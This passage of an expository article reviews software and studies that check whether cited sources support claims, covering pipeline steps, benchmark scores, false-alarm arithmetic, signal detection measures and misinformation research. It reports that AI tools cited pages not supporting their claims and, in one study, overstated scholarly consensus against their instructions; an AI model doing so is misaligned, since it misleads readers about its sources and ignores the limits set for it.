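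GPTZero blamed AI hallucinations, and KPMG began an investigation. The organizations know which AI systems they use, so their objections are strong evidence that the descriptions were wrong. The cause is less certain, because people can also misdescribe a company without AI. A check for fabricated references would not have caught these errors, because the claims were about real organizations.

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents, including South Africa's draft policy on AI.

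On July 6, 2026, Umeå University received an anonymous report alleging that *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI there, contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. The university referred the case to Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct, as Swedish rules require. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said the errors were "ordinary editing mistakes". Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reported in September that the board had dismissed the case.

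The dismissal means there is no finding of misconduct against Dignum. It doesn't show that every reference in the book is correct, and Dignum didn't claim that. Swedish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally or through gross negligence, so ordinary citation mistakes don't count.

The same board did find misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis, which it said contained 14 fabricated references. According to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*, the reference list included sources that don't exist and wrong titles and DOIs. The researcher denied using AI and was allowed to keep the doctorate.

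## Checking automatically whether a source supports a claim

To catch a miscitation, a program has to compare the claim with the source's text, not just confirm that the source exists. Software can now make this comparison for about a cent per citation, but it still makes many mistakes on real citations. Its best scores come mostly from small or artificial test sets.

Most of these programs follow roughly the same five steps:

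| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | The citing text | One statement and one source | The statement includes text that the citation doesn't cover |
| Rewrite the claim | The statement and its context | A sentence that makes sense by itself | The new sentence drops or changes part of the claim |
| Find the passages | The claim and the source | A few relevant sentences | The source is behind a paywall, or the support is in a table |
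| Judge support | The claim and the passages | A verdict | The model mistakes a shared topic for support |
| Explain the verdict | The verdict and the passages | A quotation or a reason | The model alters the quotation |

### Extracting the claim

The program must first determine which words a citation covers. *RefVerifier* (2026), which presents a tool for peer reviewers, uses the whole sentence that contains the citation, while He and colleagues usually keep only the clause or clauses just before the citation mark. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a single citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

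This choice affects the error rate. If an author writes three sentences of opinion and then a statistic with a link, the broadest rule counts the opinions as unsupported, even though the author never meant the link to support them. When an author cites a source once for a whole paragraph, the narrowest rule covers only the paragraph's last clause.

A source may support only part of a compound claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, instructs its checker to split a claim into its factual parts and look for direct support for each. In one of its examples, the claim is "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", but the source mentions only the launch. The same instructions also work for claims that need several sources.

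### Rewriting the claim

In August 2026, He and colleagues published the most detailed study of this step. They collected 1,444 citations from open-access articles in library and information science, and three specialists labeled each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The dataset also includes the relevant sentences from each source and a manually cleaned-up version of each claim.

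Their system has GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each claim in three steps:

1. **Scope:** The model keeps the part that the source has to support and removes the citing author's own additions, such as examples and implications.
2. **Perspective:** It rewrites the claim as a sentence that begins with "The study". He and colleagues had noticed that models given a phrase like "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report that" sometimes fail to recognize that Boyd and Ellison wrote the source in front of them.
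3. **Propositions:** It puts everything the source has to support into one sentence and joins the parts with "and", so that the checker doesn't overlook one of them.

For example, an author might write, "Smith (2015) showed that most users message people they already know and rarely add strangers, which is why we studied school friends." The rewritten claim would be "The study shows that most users message people they already know and that they rarely add strangers."

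He and colleagues measured the effect with macro F1. The F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a checker with a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 80 percent has an F1 of 0.69. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. If there are three possible verdicts and 80 of 100 citations are accurate, a checker that labels every citation accurate is right 80 percent of the time but has a macro F1 of only about 0.30.

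He and colleagues tested 18 models as judges and compared each one's best result with and without rewriting. All 18 improved with rewriting. The average rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for nine smaller models they had trained on the task, and from 0.47 to 0.56 for nine large language models they hadn't. The abstract gives the gains as 12 and 10 percent, but these are percentage points. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are about 27 and 20 percent.

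This comparison slightly favors rewriting, because each model's best result was chosen from seven setups with rewriting but only three without, all on the same 144 test citations. In a stricter comparison, which kept the same search model and changed only the search wording, the smaller models averaged 0.55 with the rewritten claim and 0.44 with the original, so most of the gain seems to be real.

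Rewriting the claims helped mainly by improving the search, which found 64 percent of the relevant sentences, up from 50 percent. Showing the rewritten claim to the smaller models that made the final judgment added only 0.02 to their score.

The best fully automatic setups scored 0.69. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 0.75 when people had written the claims and chosen the evidence, so it still gave many wrong verdicts with good inputs. The results come from a single academic field, and only one model did the rewriting and searching.

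Checking one citation cost between 1.1 and 1.2 cents, mostly for the search, in which the model reads the whole paper. At that price, checking a report with 300 claim-source pairs would cost less than $4.

### Finding the relevant passages

The program has to obtain a source before searching it. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tried to retrieve 412 scientific papers and got the abstracts of 95 percent but the full text of only 81 percent.

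Paywalls can have a much larger effect. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles. With a university library login, the number found rose from 42 to 82 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from 15 to 79 for Anthropic's Claude Code. Some older articles were online only as scanned images, so a text search couldn't find the phrase in them.

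A checker that can't open a paper should return "cannot be checked", but some systems use the abstract instead. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research by itself, asks a language model whether the abstract supports the claim. Abstracts leave out most methods, conditions and detailed results, so a checker that reads only the abstract may flag a claim about a detail even though the full paper supports it, or pass a claim whose main qualification appears later in the paper.

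He and colleagues split each paper into sentences and search those, so their method could also easily miss a number that appears only in a table.

In two studies, models were worse at detecting citation errors when given the entire paper than when given selected sentences from it. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, had a macro F1 of 0.38 with the abstract and ten selected sentences, and 0.35 with the full text. The difference was larger in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu), where Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, caught 25 percent of errors when it received the whole article, and 51 percent when a search program had first picked out five sentences.

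### Judging support

#### Trained models

In a June 2026 study, Huang and colleagues compared trained and untrained models on two datasets. One, SciFact, consists of claims written by experts, each stating a single finding, and its labels depend only on the abstracts. The other contains 222 of the real citations that Smith and Cumberledge had checked in general science journals.

Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, labeled 87 percent of the SciFact claims as supported. It relied on shared keywords. For example, it accepted a claim that 90 percent of sudden infant deaths happen before the age of six months, although the abstract mentioned neither number. Training fixed this mistake and raised the model's macro F1 on SciFact from 0.36 to 0.87.

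The trained model still made some errors. It passed a claim that Nigerians were the largest group of doctors in the United States who had trained in sub-Saharan Africa, although the abstract reported only that their number had grown the most.

On the real citations, the same model scored only about 0.50, slightly below the 0.53 scored by SciBERT, a much smaller model from 2019. Huang and colleagues conclude that training large language models improves detection. This is true compared with giving them instructions alone, but not compared with using SciBERT on real citations.

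All of the models were poor at finding the errors. No model had an F1 above 0.30 for citations that the source supported only partly or not at all. The dataset contains at most about 30 such citations, so this figure is rough.

#### Reading the abstract first

Sadeghi and colleagues at FirstPrinciples, a company that develops AI tools for research, built a system called DeepSciVerify. It first gives the cited paper's abstract to GPT-5.4. If the model outputs "supports" or "contradicts", the check ends. Otherwise, the system searches the full text for up to two relevant passages and uses the older GPT-4 to reach a verdict.

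They chose this combination because the models make opposite errors. With only the abstract, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "not enough information" for 33 percent of supported claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, accepted 34 percent of the claims for which the abstract had too little information. A model that accepts too few claims suits the first step, because the claims it doesn't accept are then checked more closely.

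The system gave the right verdict for about 87 percent of 91 test claims, which is about four more claims than GPT-4 got right from abstracts alone. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 92 percent, so the improvement could be due to chance. The contradicted claims were also artificial. An earlier model produced them by negating real sentences, whereas an author who misreads a source rarely states the exact opposite of what it says.

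The design also has a weakness that this test can't reveal. If the abstract seems to support a claim, the program doesn't open the full text, where any conditions on that claim usually appear.

Sadeghi and Khajavi describe in *Lab Notes* a similar system, CiteVerify, which FirstPrinciples uses to check its own AI-written physics reports. CiteVerify first removes references it can't confirm, a task the company studied separately in *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026). It then compares each remaining claim with the cited source's abstract and, if necessary, with passages from the full text.

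CiteVerify analyzed 46 reports from each of two versions of the report generator. It classified 65 of the 3,293 claim-source pairs from the first version as contradicted, and 86 of the 4,611 from the second. Sadeghi and Khajavi attribute the increase to stricter evaluation of a larger set, but the set's size is enough to explain it, because the rate fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. They don't compare CiteVerify's verdicts with human ones, so its accuracy is unknown.

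#### Following the citations

Wu, Zhao and colleagues' *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (spring 2026) also looks beyond the cited paper, adding up to ten of that paper's own references, chosen for their similarity to the claim. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then checks each link in this chain. Because this is slow, they train a graph neural network, a model that works on the network of papers and citations, to imitate the language model's reasoning. This approach is about ten times faster than asking the language model about each citation directly.

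The method had an F1 of 0.92 on RED, a set of journal citations with human labels, 0.82 on SciFact and 0.83 on a set of computer science papers. But the RED test had only 50 pairs, and half of the citations in RED are miscitations, far more than in a normal text. The published scores are consistent with 22 correct flags, two misses and two false alarms. If one citation in ten were a miscitation, only 57 percent of the flags from a checker with the same error rates would be correct. Removing the chain of sources lowered the F1 on RED to 0.84, a difference of about four pairs.

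| Study | Test data | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 144 real citations in library science | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano | Macro F1 0.69 |
| Huang and colleagues | SciFact, claims written by experts | Trained Qwen-2.5-7B | Macro F1 0.87 |
| Huang and colleagues | 222 real citations in general science | Trained SciBERT | Macro F1 0.53 |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 91 citation sentences, some artificially negated | GPT-5.4, then GPT-4 | Macro F1 0.82 |
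| Wu and colleagues | 50 journal citations from a half-miscited set | Graph neural network trained with Qwen3-8B | F1 0.92 |

We can't rank the methods by these scores, because the datasets and labels differ. But Huang and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of data, and every model that scored well on SciFact did far worse on real citations. A high score on SciFact is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a report or forum post.

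### Explaining the verdict

A verdict alone is of little use to an author, who would have to repeat the search to check it. The checker in *Dr.Credit* returns only a number, which is enough for training a model but not for revising a text. The manuscript-checking program citefact gives a verbatim quote from the source with each verdict.

Ordinary software can confirm that a passage quoted by a model appears in the source. He et al. match every sentence their search model returns to a sentence in the paper, and fewer than 0.1 percent have no match. Al Kalbani et al. gave three AI tools the 102 articles on the Spanish plume and asked for a supporting quotation from each article. All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude Code were exact. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. Only 42 of the other 94 were on the page it named.

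A genuine quotation may not justify the verdict. Huang and colleagues tried explaining the model's answer another way, by removing words from the input one at a time and measuring how much the answer changed. This shows which words influenced the answer, but not whether they were a good reason for it.

### How many of Sarol's flags were false alarms

Sarol and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how common miscitation is, checking 2,898 citations of the 100 most cited articles in an open-access biomedical archive. The model flagged 981 of them, or 34 percent, as wrong. That is twice the 17 percent that Baethge and Jergas found when they pooled audits done by hand, which suggests that many of the flags were false alarms.

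Much of the gap may come from a broader definition of an error. For an earlier paper, *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024), Sarol, Ming and colleagues had life sciences students label 3,063 citations of highly cited papers. The students found errors in 39 percent, counting second-hand citations, oversimplifications, and citations that left it unclear what the author had taken from the source. The model's 34 percent isn't high by that standard.

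Many individual flags were probably still wrong. On citations with human labels, the model was right 69 percent of the time and caught 113 of 220 errors. Sarol and colleagues don't give the number of sound citations in this test, but their other results imply a minimum:

1. When the model received the whole article at once, it was also right 69 percent of the time, but it caught only 55 of the 220 errors and missed 165.
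2. Those 165 misses can't exceed the 31 percent of verdicts that were wrong. The test therefore had at least 165/0.31, or about 532, citations, of which about 312 were sound.
3. In a test of that size, the better method also made 165 mistakes. It missed 107 errors, so the other 58 mistakes were false alarms.

The better method therefore wrongly flagged at least 58 of 312 sound citations, or about 19 percent. A larger test set would imply a higher rate. These figures are approximate because the published accuracy is rounded.

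The share of false alarms among the 981 flags then depends on the true error rate. If the model caught 51 percent of errors here too, the flags would divide as follows:

| True error rate | Correct flags per 100 citations | False alarms per 100 citations | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9 | 25 | About 74% |
| 39% | 20 | 14 | About 41% |

The first row would require the model to wrongly flag 30 percent of sound citations. If the labeled test had the same share of errors as the students' full set, the false alarm rate was closer to 20 percent. The second row is therefore more plausible under the broad definition. In that case, about two fifths of the flags are false alarms, but the total is still slightly too low because the model also missed 19 errors per 100 citations.

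The screening also found that 98 of the 100 cited articles had been miscited at least once. This adds little evidence of widespread miscitation, because each article had 29 citations on average. If every citation had been sound and the model had wrongly flagged 20 percent of them at random, almost every article would still have received at least one flag.

Human disagreement limits how well any checker can do on this dataset. The students' agreement on whether a citation was accurate had a kappa of only 0.31, compared with about 0.75 in He and colleagues' project. The students later reconciled or reviewed their labels, but some doubtful ones probably remain.

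### How well AI systems cite sources in their own answers

Researchers use the same kind of software to check citations in AI-written text. An early example is SourceCheckup, which Wu and another team published in 2025. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, SourceCheckup tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their medical statements. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' summary of the results, between 50 and 90 percent of the answers from seven models were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

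The two figures are compatible, because a single bad statement is enough to make an answer "not fully supported".

*Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on research questions that required web searches. A program extracted each claim and opened the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

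For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the study calls "frontier", at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, while GPT-5.4 had 48 percent. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily trust a model's report too much.

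These support scores are probably too low. The program applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, and it counts a claim as unsupported if the judge's verdict is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand while adjusting the judge, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched human ones. In OpenBioRQ, only 11 to 16 percent of real references failed to support their claims.

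More searching seemed to make the citations worse. The cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make at most two tool calls, such as web searches, but only 17 percent when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

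Al Kalbani and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used more recent models and human experts. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each wrote an essay based on the 102 articles. Two specialists rated the essays without knowing which tool wrote each one. The average ratings for truthfulness ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. The specialists didn't count unsupported statements, so these ratings can't show whether citation has improved since the earlier studies.

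They did find serious errors. Both direct quotations in NotebookLM's essay had wrong citations. The essay attributed one to an article that doesn't contain it, when the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. All three tools described agreement in the literature more confidently than the articles justified, although their instructions forbade claiming a consensus that the sources didn't show.

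The tools also labeled between 40 and 79 percent of the articles that mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it. A checker with this tendency would accept a passing remark as evidence.

### Tools for forum posts and essays

Most of this software is designed for academic papers with reference lists, but forum posts and essays usually link to web pages. Onweller and colleagues' program can read links in Markdown, a format that many forums use, but they tested it only on reports written by AI.

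citefact also accepts Markdown files. It runs its cheapest checks first. The program confirms that every citation has an entry in the bibliography and a source document, and that every direct quotation appears in its source. Neither check needs a language model. Only then does it ask a model whether each source supports its claim, at a cost of a few cents per source.

RoastMyPost, from the nonprofit QURI, uses language models to comment on drafts of blog posts and essays, with separate checks for problems such as factual errors and broken links. A draft can pass both of these checks and still contain a bad citation, because a true sentence can link to a working page that doesn't support it.

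There seem to be no published measurements of how accurately RoastMyPost, citefact, and the checker on QURI's Longterm Wiki judge whether a source supports a claim. Authors can still use these tools to find passages worth rereading, but a clean result is not good evidence that the citations are right.

### When "supported" is the right answer but not enough

Suppose a forum post states that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30 percent, and cites the 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues. A good checker would rewrite the claim as "The study reports that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30 percent." It would then find the sentence where Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters outperformed the analysts by "roughly" 30 percent, quote it, and return "supported."

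"Supported" is the correct verdict even though the claim misdescribes the original study, because the checker's task is to compare the post with the paper it cites, and that paper contains the claim. If the checker returned "unsupported" based on other sources, the post's author would open the paper, find the claim and conclude that the tool doesn't work.

The verdict is also not enough, because the 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues misdescribes an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues, which had no group made up only of superforecasters. To catch this error, the checker has to examine a second claim-source pair, the sentence in the 2017 paper and the study it cites.

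Many checkers don't take this step. Sarol and colleagues labeled second-hand citations separately but merged that category with "accurate" when they trained their model, so the model can't identify them. The labels used by He and colleagues include no such category. Wu and colleagues' method follows a paper's own references, but an unpublished study may be missing from the network of papers the method searches.

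*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a cited source's original claims to check whether the citing text has distorted them. The system could check the citation in the 2017 paper this way. It also gives less weight to sources that share authors or institutions or are close together in the citation network, so it would be less likely to treat several papers that repeat the claim as independent confirmation.

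A simpler program could at least warn the author when the supporting sentence it finds has its own citation. For this post, it would report: "Supported by Mellers and colleagues, who cite Goldstein and colleagues for this result. Original study not checked."

Checking the original study is harder. A language model given both texts could misread the original in light of the later summary, as Arb's auditors did. It may do better if it describes what the original study compared before it is given the later summary.

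## Measuring false alarms and missed errors

A checker's recall, also called the hit rate (*H*), is the share of bad citations that it flags, and its false alarm rate (*F*) is the share of sound citations that it flags. Together, these rates show whether the checker is too credulous, too dismissive, or unable to tell bad citations from sound ones.

### How many flags are right

If 15 of 100 citations are bad, and a checker flags 80 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones, then 59 percent of its flags are correct.

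A checker's flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, which is close to the 0.14 percent that İlter's re-audit found. A checker that catches all 14 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine references raises about 100 false alarms. Only about one in eight of its flags is correct, even though it is right about 99 percent of the references.

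If π is the share of citations that are bad, the share of flags that are right is

π*H* / (π*H* + (1 − π)*F*)

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the same formula to software that detects AI-generated images. If 1 percent of images are AI-generated, and the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, only about 48 percent of the images it flags are AI-generated.

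Odds are often easier to work with, because a flag multiplies the odds that a citation is bad by *H*/*F*. In the first example this ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 15:85 to 120:85. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, estimates that only 4 percent of flags from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, would be correct if 2 percent of references were bad. That implies a ratio of about 2, so a flag only about doubles the odds. A more cautious checker caught fewer bad references but did better in the same comparison because it raised far fewer false alarms.

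If a checker flags 80 percent of bad citations (*H*) and 10 percent of good ones (*F*), 89 percent of its flags would be correct on a test set where half of the citations are bad, but only 1 percent would be correct if 0.14 percent were bad. Anyone who knows *H* and *F* can recalculate the share of correct flags for a text with a different proportion of bad citations, as long as its errors are about as hard to spot.

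### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a checker can tell bad citations from sound ones and how readily it flags citations. It assumes that the checker gives each citation a level of suspicion and flags every citation above some cutoff. It also assumes that bad citations get higher levels on average, but that some sound citations get higher levels than some bad ones.

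The theory gives one number for the checker's skill, or sensitivity (*d′*), and one for its cutoff, or criterion (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A checker with a *d′* of 0 flags bad and sound citations at the same rate. A *c* of 0 puts the cutoff halfway between the averages of the two groups, and a lower *c* means the checker flags more citations.

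For the checker in the first example, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. This table compares it with two others on 100 citations, 15 of them bad:

| Checker | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 12 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Dismissive | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 | 14.3 | 34 | 0.8 |
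| Credulous | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 6 | 0.9 | 9 |

All three checkers are about equally skilled. A developer could make the credulous checker behave much like the balanced one just by lowering its cutoff. A checker with a low *d′* needs better evidence or better judgment, because moving its cutoff only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

The share of correct verdicts doesn't show this difference. On these 100 citations, the credulous checker scores highest, at about 90 percent, even though it misses nine of the 15 errors. The balanced checker scores 88.5 percent and the dismissive one 65 percent. On a test set in which half of the citations are bad, the credulous checker would score lowest.

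These formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If a checker gives each citation a score, its developers can avoid this assumption by trying every cutoff and plotting *H* against *F*. The area under the resulting curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

The formulas also fail if *H* or *F* is 0 or 1, since *z* is then infinite. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses a common correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items.

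Small tests give very rough estimates. If a checker catches 12 of 15 bad citations, the 95 percent interval for its hit rate runs from 55 to 93 percent. Even if its false alarm rate were known to be exactly 10 percent, *d′* could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8.

### When to flag a citation

The best cutoff depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *q* the probability that a particular citation is bad. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*A*, and passing it has an expected cost of *qM*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*A* is less than *qM*, which means when

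*q* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs.

The threshold is 50 percent if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 20 percent if a miss is four times as harmful. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, an article on medical tests, uses the same reasoning in reverse. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

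A checker can be right to flag a citation that is probably sound, because a missed error does more harm the more an argument depends on the citation. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the bank's potential loss grows with the size of the payment.

Suppose an argument depends on a citation, and missing an error in it is nine times as bad as checking it unnecessarily. The citation is then worth checking if it has more than a 10 percent chance of being bad. If 15 percent of such citations are bad, each one has a 15 percent chance of being bad before anyone has looked at it, so someone should check them all.

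The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. It is small if the author only has to reread a page. If the flag leads to a public accusation of inventing sources, a false alarm might do 19 times as much harm as a miss, which puts the threshold for flagging at 95 percent.

The best of the three checkers also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. For a text with 15 bad citations in 100, the credulous checker's errors do the least total harm if a miss is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. The balanced checker is best from there up to about 11 times, and the dismissive checker is best above that. A checker that flags 40 percent of sound citations could suit a team reviewing the central argument of a government report, but most bloggers would soon stop using it.

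The threshold works only if the checker's probabilities are realistic. A checker trained on a set in which half of the citations are bad will usually overestimate the chance that a citation in an ordinary text is bad. Elkan shows how to correct for this. Suppose the checker gives a citation an 80 percent probability of being bad, or odds of 4 to 1, but only 10 percent of citations in the new text are bad, which is odds of 1 to 9. The corrected odds are 4 × 1/9, a probability of about 31 percent. The correction assumes that errors in the new text resemble those in the training set, which may not be true if the training errors were artificial.

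### Games that made people more suspicious

Research on misinformation shows how easily greater strictness can be mistaken for greater skill. In the online game Bad News, players act as fake-news creators and win followers with tricks such as conspiracy theories and emotional language. The game is meant to help players recognize these tricks elsewhere, an approach known as inoculation or prebunking.

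Basol and colleagues reported in *Good News about Bad News* (2020) that playing the game *Bad News* made people rate false posts as less reliable, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations compared with a group that played Tetris. But the result would have been the same if the game had made people more suspicious of all posts, including true ones. The main analysis covered the false posts, and the test included 18 of those and only three true ones.

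Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They measured discrimination with the AUC, and bias with an index that runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people call more items false. These are some of the results:

| Group | People | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
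|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Go Viral!, first study | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, second study | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group in the second Go Viral! study | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Players in all four groups became more suspicious but got little better at telling true items from fake ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games did not improve discrimination when the true and fake items were comparable. Their title omits this condition, and the AUC rose significantly in some groups, including the largest. However, the largest study had no control group and used only five news items, and in the second Go Viral! study the control group improved too.

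*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four new experiments with 353 students in Canada, which included more true posts than earlier experiments. Playing Bad News lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, but did not change the AUC, a measure of how well players told true posts from false ones.

The main reply came from Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop Bad News.

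In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the analysis and now thinks it more likely that inoculation works. But he notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Pooling them would not correct any flaw they shared, such as using false items that were unrealistically easy to recognize.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, then found no evidence that Bad News helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones, although an earlier study with the same design had found such evidence. The case for inoculation in general is stronger than it was in 2023, but Bad News did not improve discrimination in new experiments by two other teams.

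### Fact-checks and warnings that lowered trust in true claims

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. They randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to a control group or one of six groups that saw different mock Facebook posts. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

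In the United States, fact-checks that emphasized who had made a false claim lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11 points. Hoes and colleagues measured discernment as the average rating of true statements minus the average rating of false ones. Only the two types of fact-check improved it in the United States. No intervention significantly improved it in Poland, and one type of news coverage made it worse. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

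Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions reduced belief in false information. In their detailed results, however, tips on spotting biased news didn't significantly reduce such belief in the United States, only the fact-checks did in Poland, and none of the interventions did in Hong Kong.

Stafford, too, misdescribes the study as an independent test of inoculation that used signal detection theory. The study tested interventions other than inoculation and compared average ratings.

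Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the results of such comparisons also depend on how strict people are. For example, the three checkers above are about equally skilled, but the simplest difference score, *H* − *F*, is 0.70 for the balanced checker, 0.55 for the dismissive one and 0.39 for the credulous one.

Study design may cause some of the added skepticism. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that skepticism can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. This might have affected the Canadian students, who saw three times as many false posts as true ones, although their control group saw the same mix. An excess of false items doesn't explain the results of Hoes and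 colleagues, whose participants were given more true statements than false ones to rate.

### How people respond to an AI's verdicts

A skilled checker is of little use if people respond badly to its verdicts. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by humans, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

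ChatGPT gave these verdicts:

| | "False" | Unsure | "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false headlines | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 true headlines | 4 | 13 | 3 |

If only "false" counts as a flag, ChatGPT had a hit rate of 90 percent, a false alarm rate of 20 percent and a *d′* of 2.12, the same as the balanced checker. If "unsure" also counts, because readers may take it as a warning, the false alarm rate rises to 85 percent and *d′* falls to about 0.9.

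ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people judge whether headlines were accurate. Discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed, was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT could hardly have had the same effect because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

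Some of ChatGPT's verdicts made people judge headlines less accurately. People were 13 points less likely to believe the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and 9 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about. These results come from exploratory analyses of a few headlines, so the word "can" in the paper's title is important. It would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that AI fact-checks make people worse at judging news overall.

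ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and a model that can search the web would probably leave fewer true headlines in doubt. But the results suggest that a citation checker should confirm sound citations as well as flag bad ones.

### A test for partisanship

A checker whose cutoff is reasonable on average can still be unfair if it passes bad citations on one side of a debate and flags sound ones on the other.

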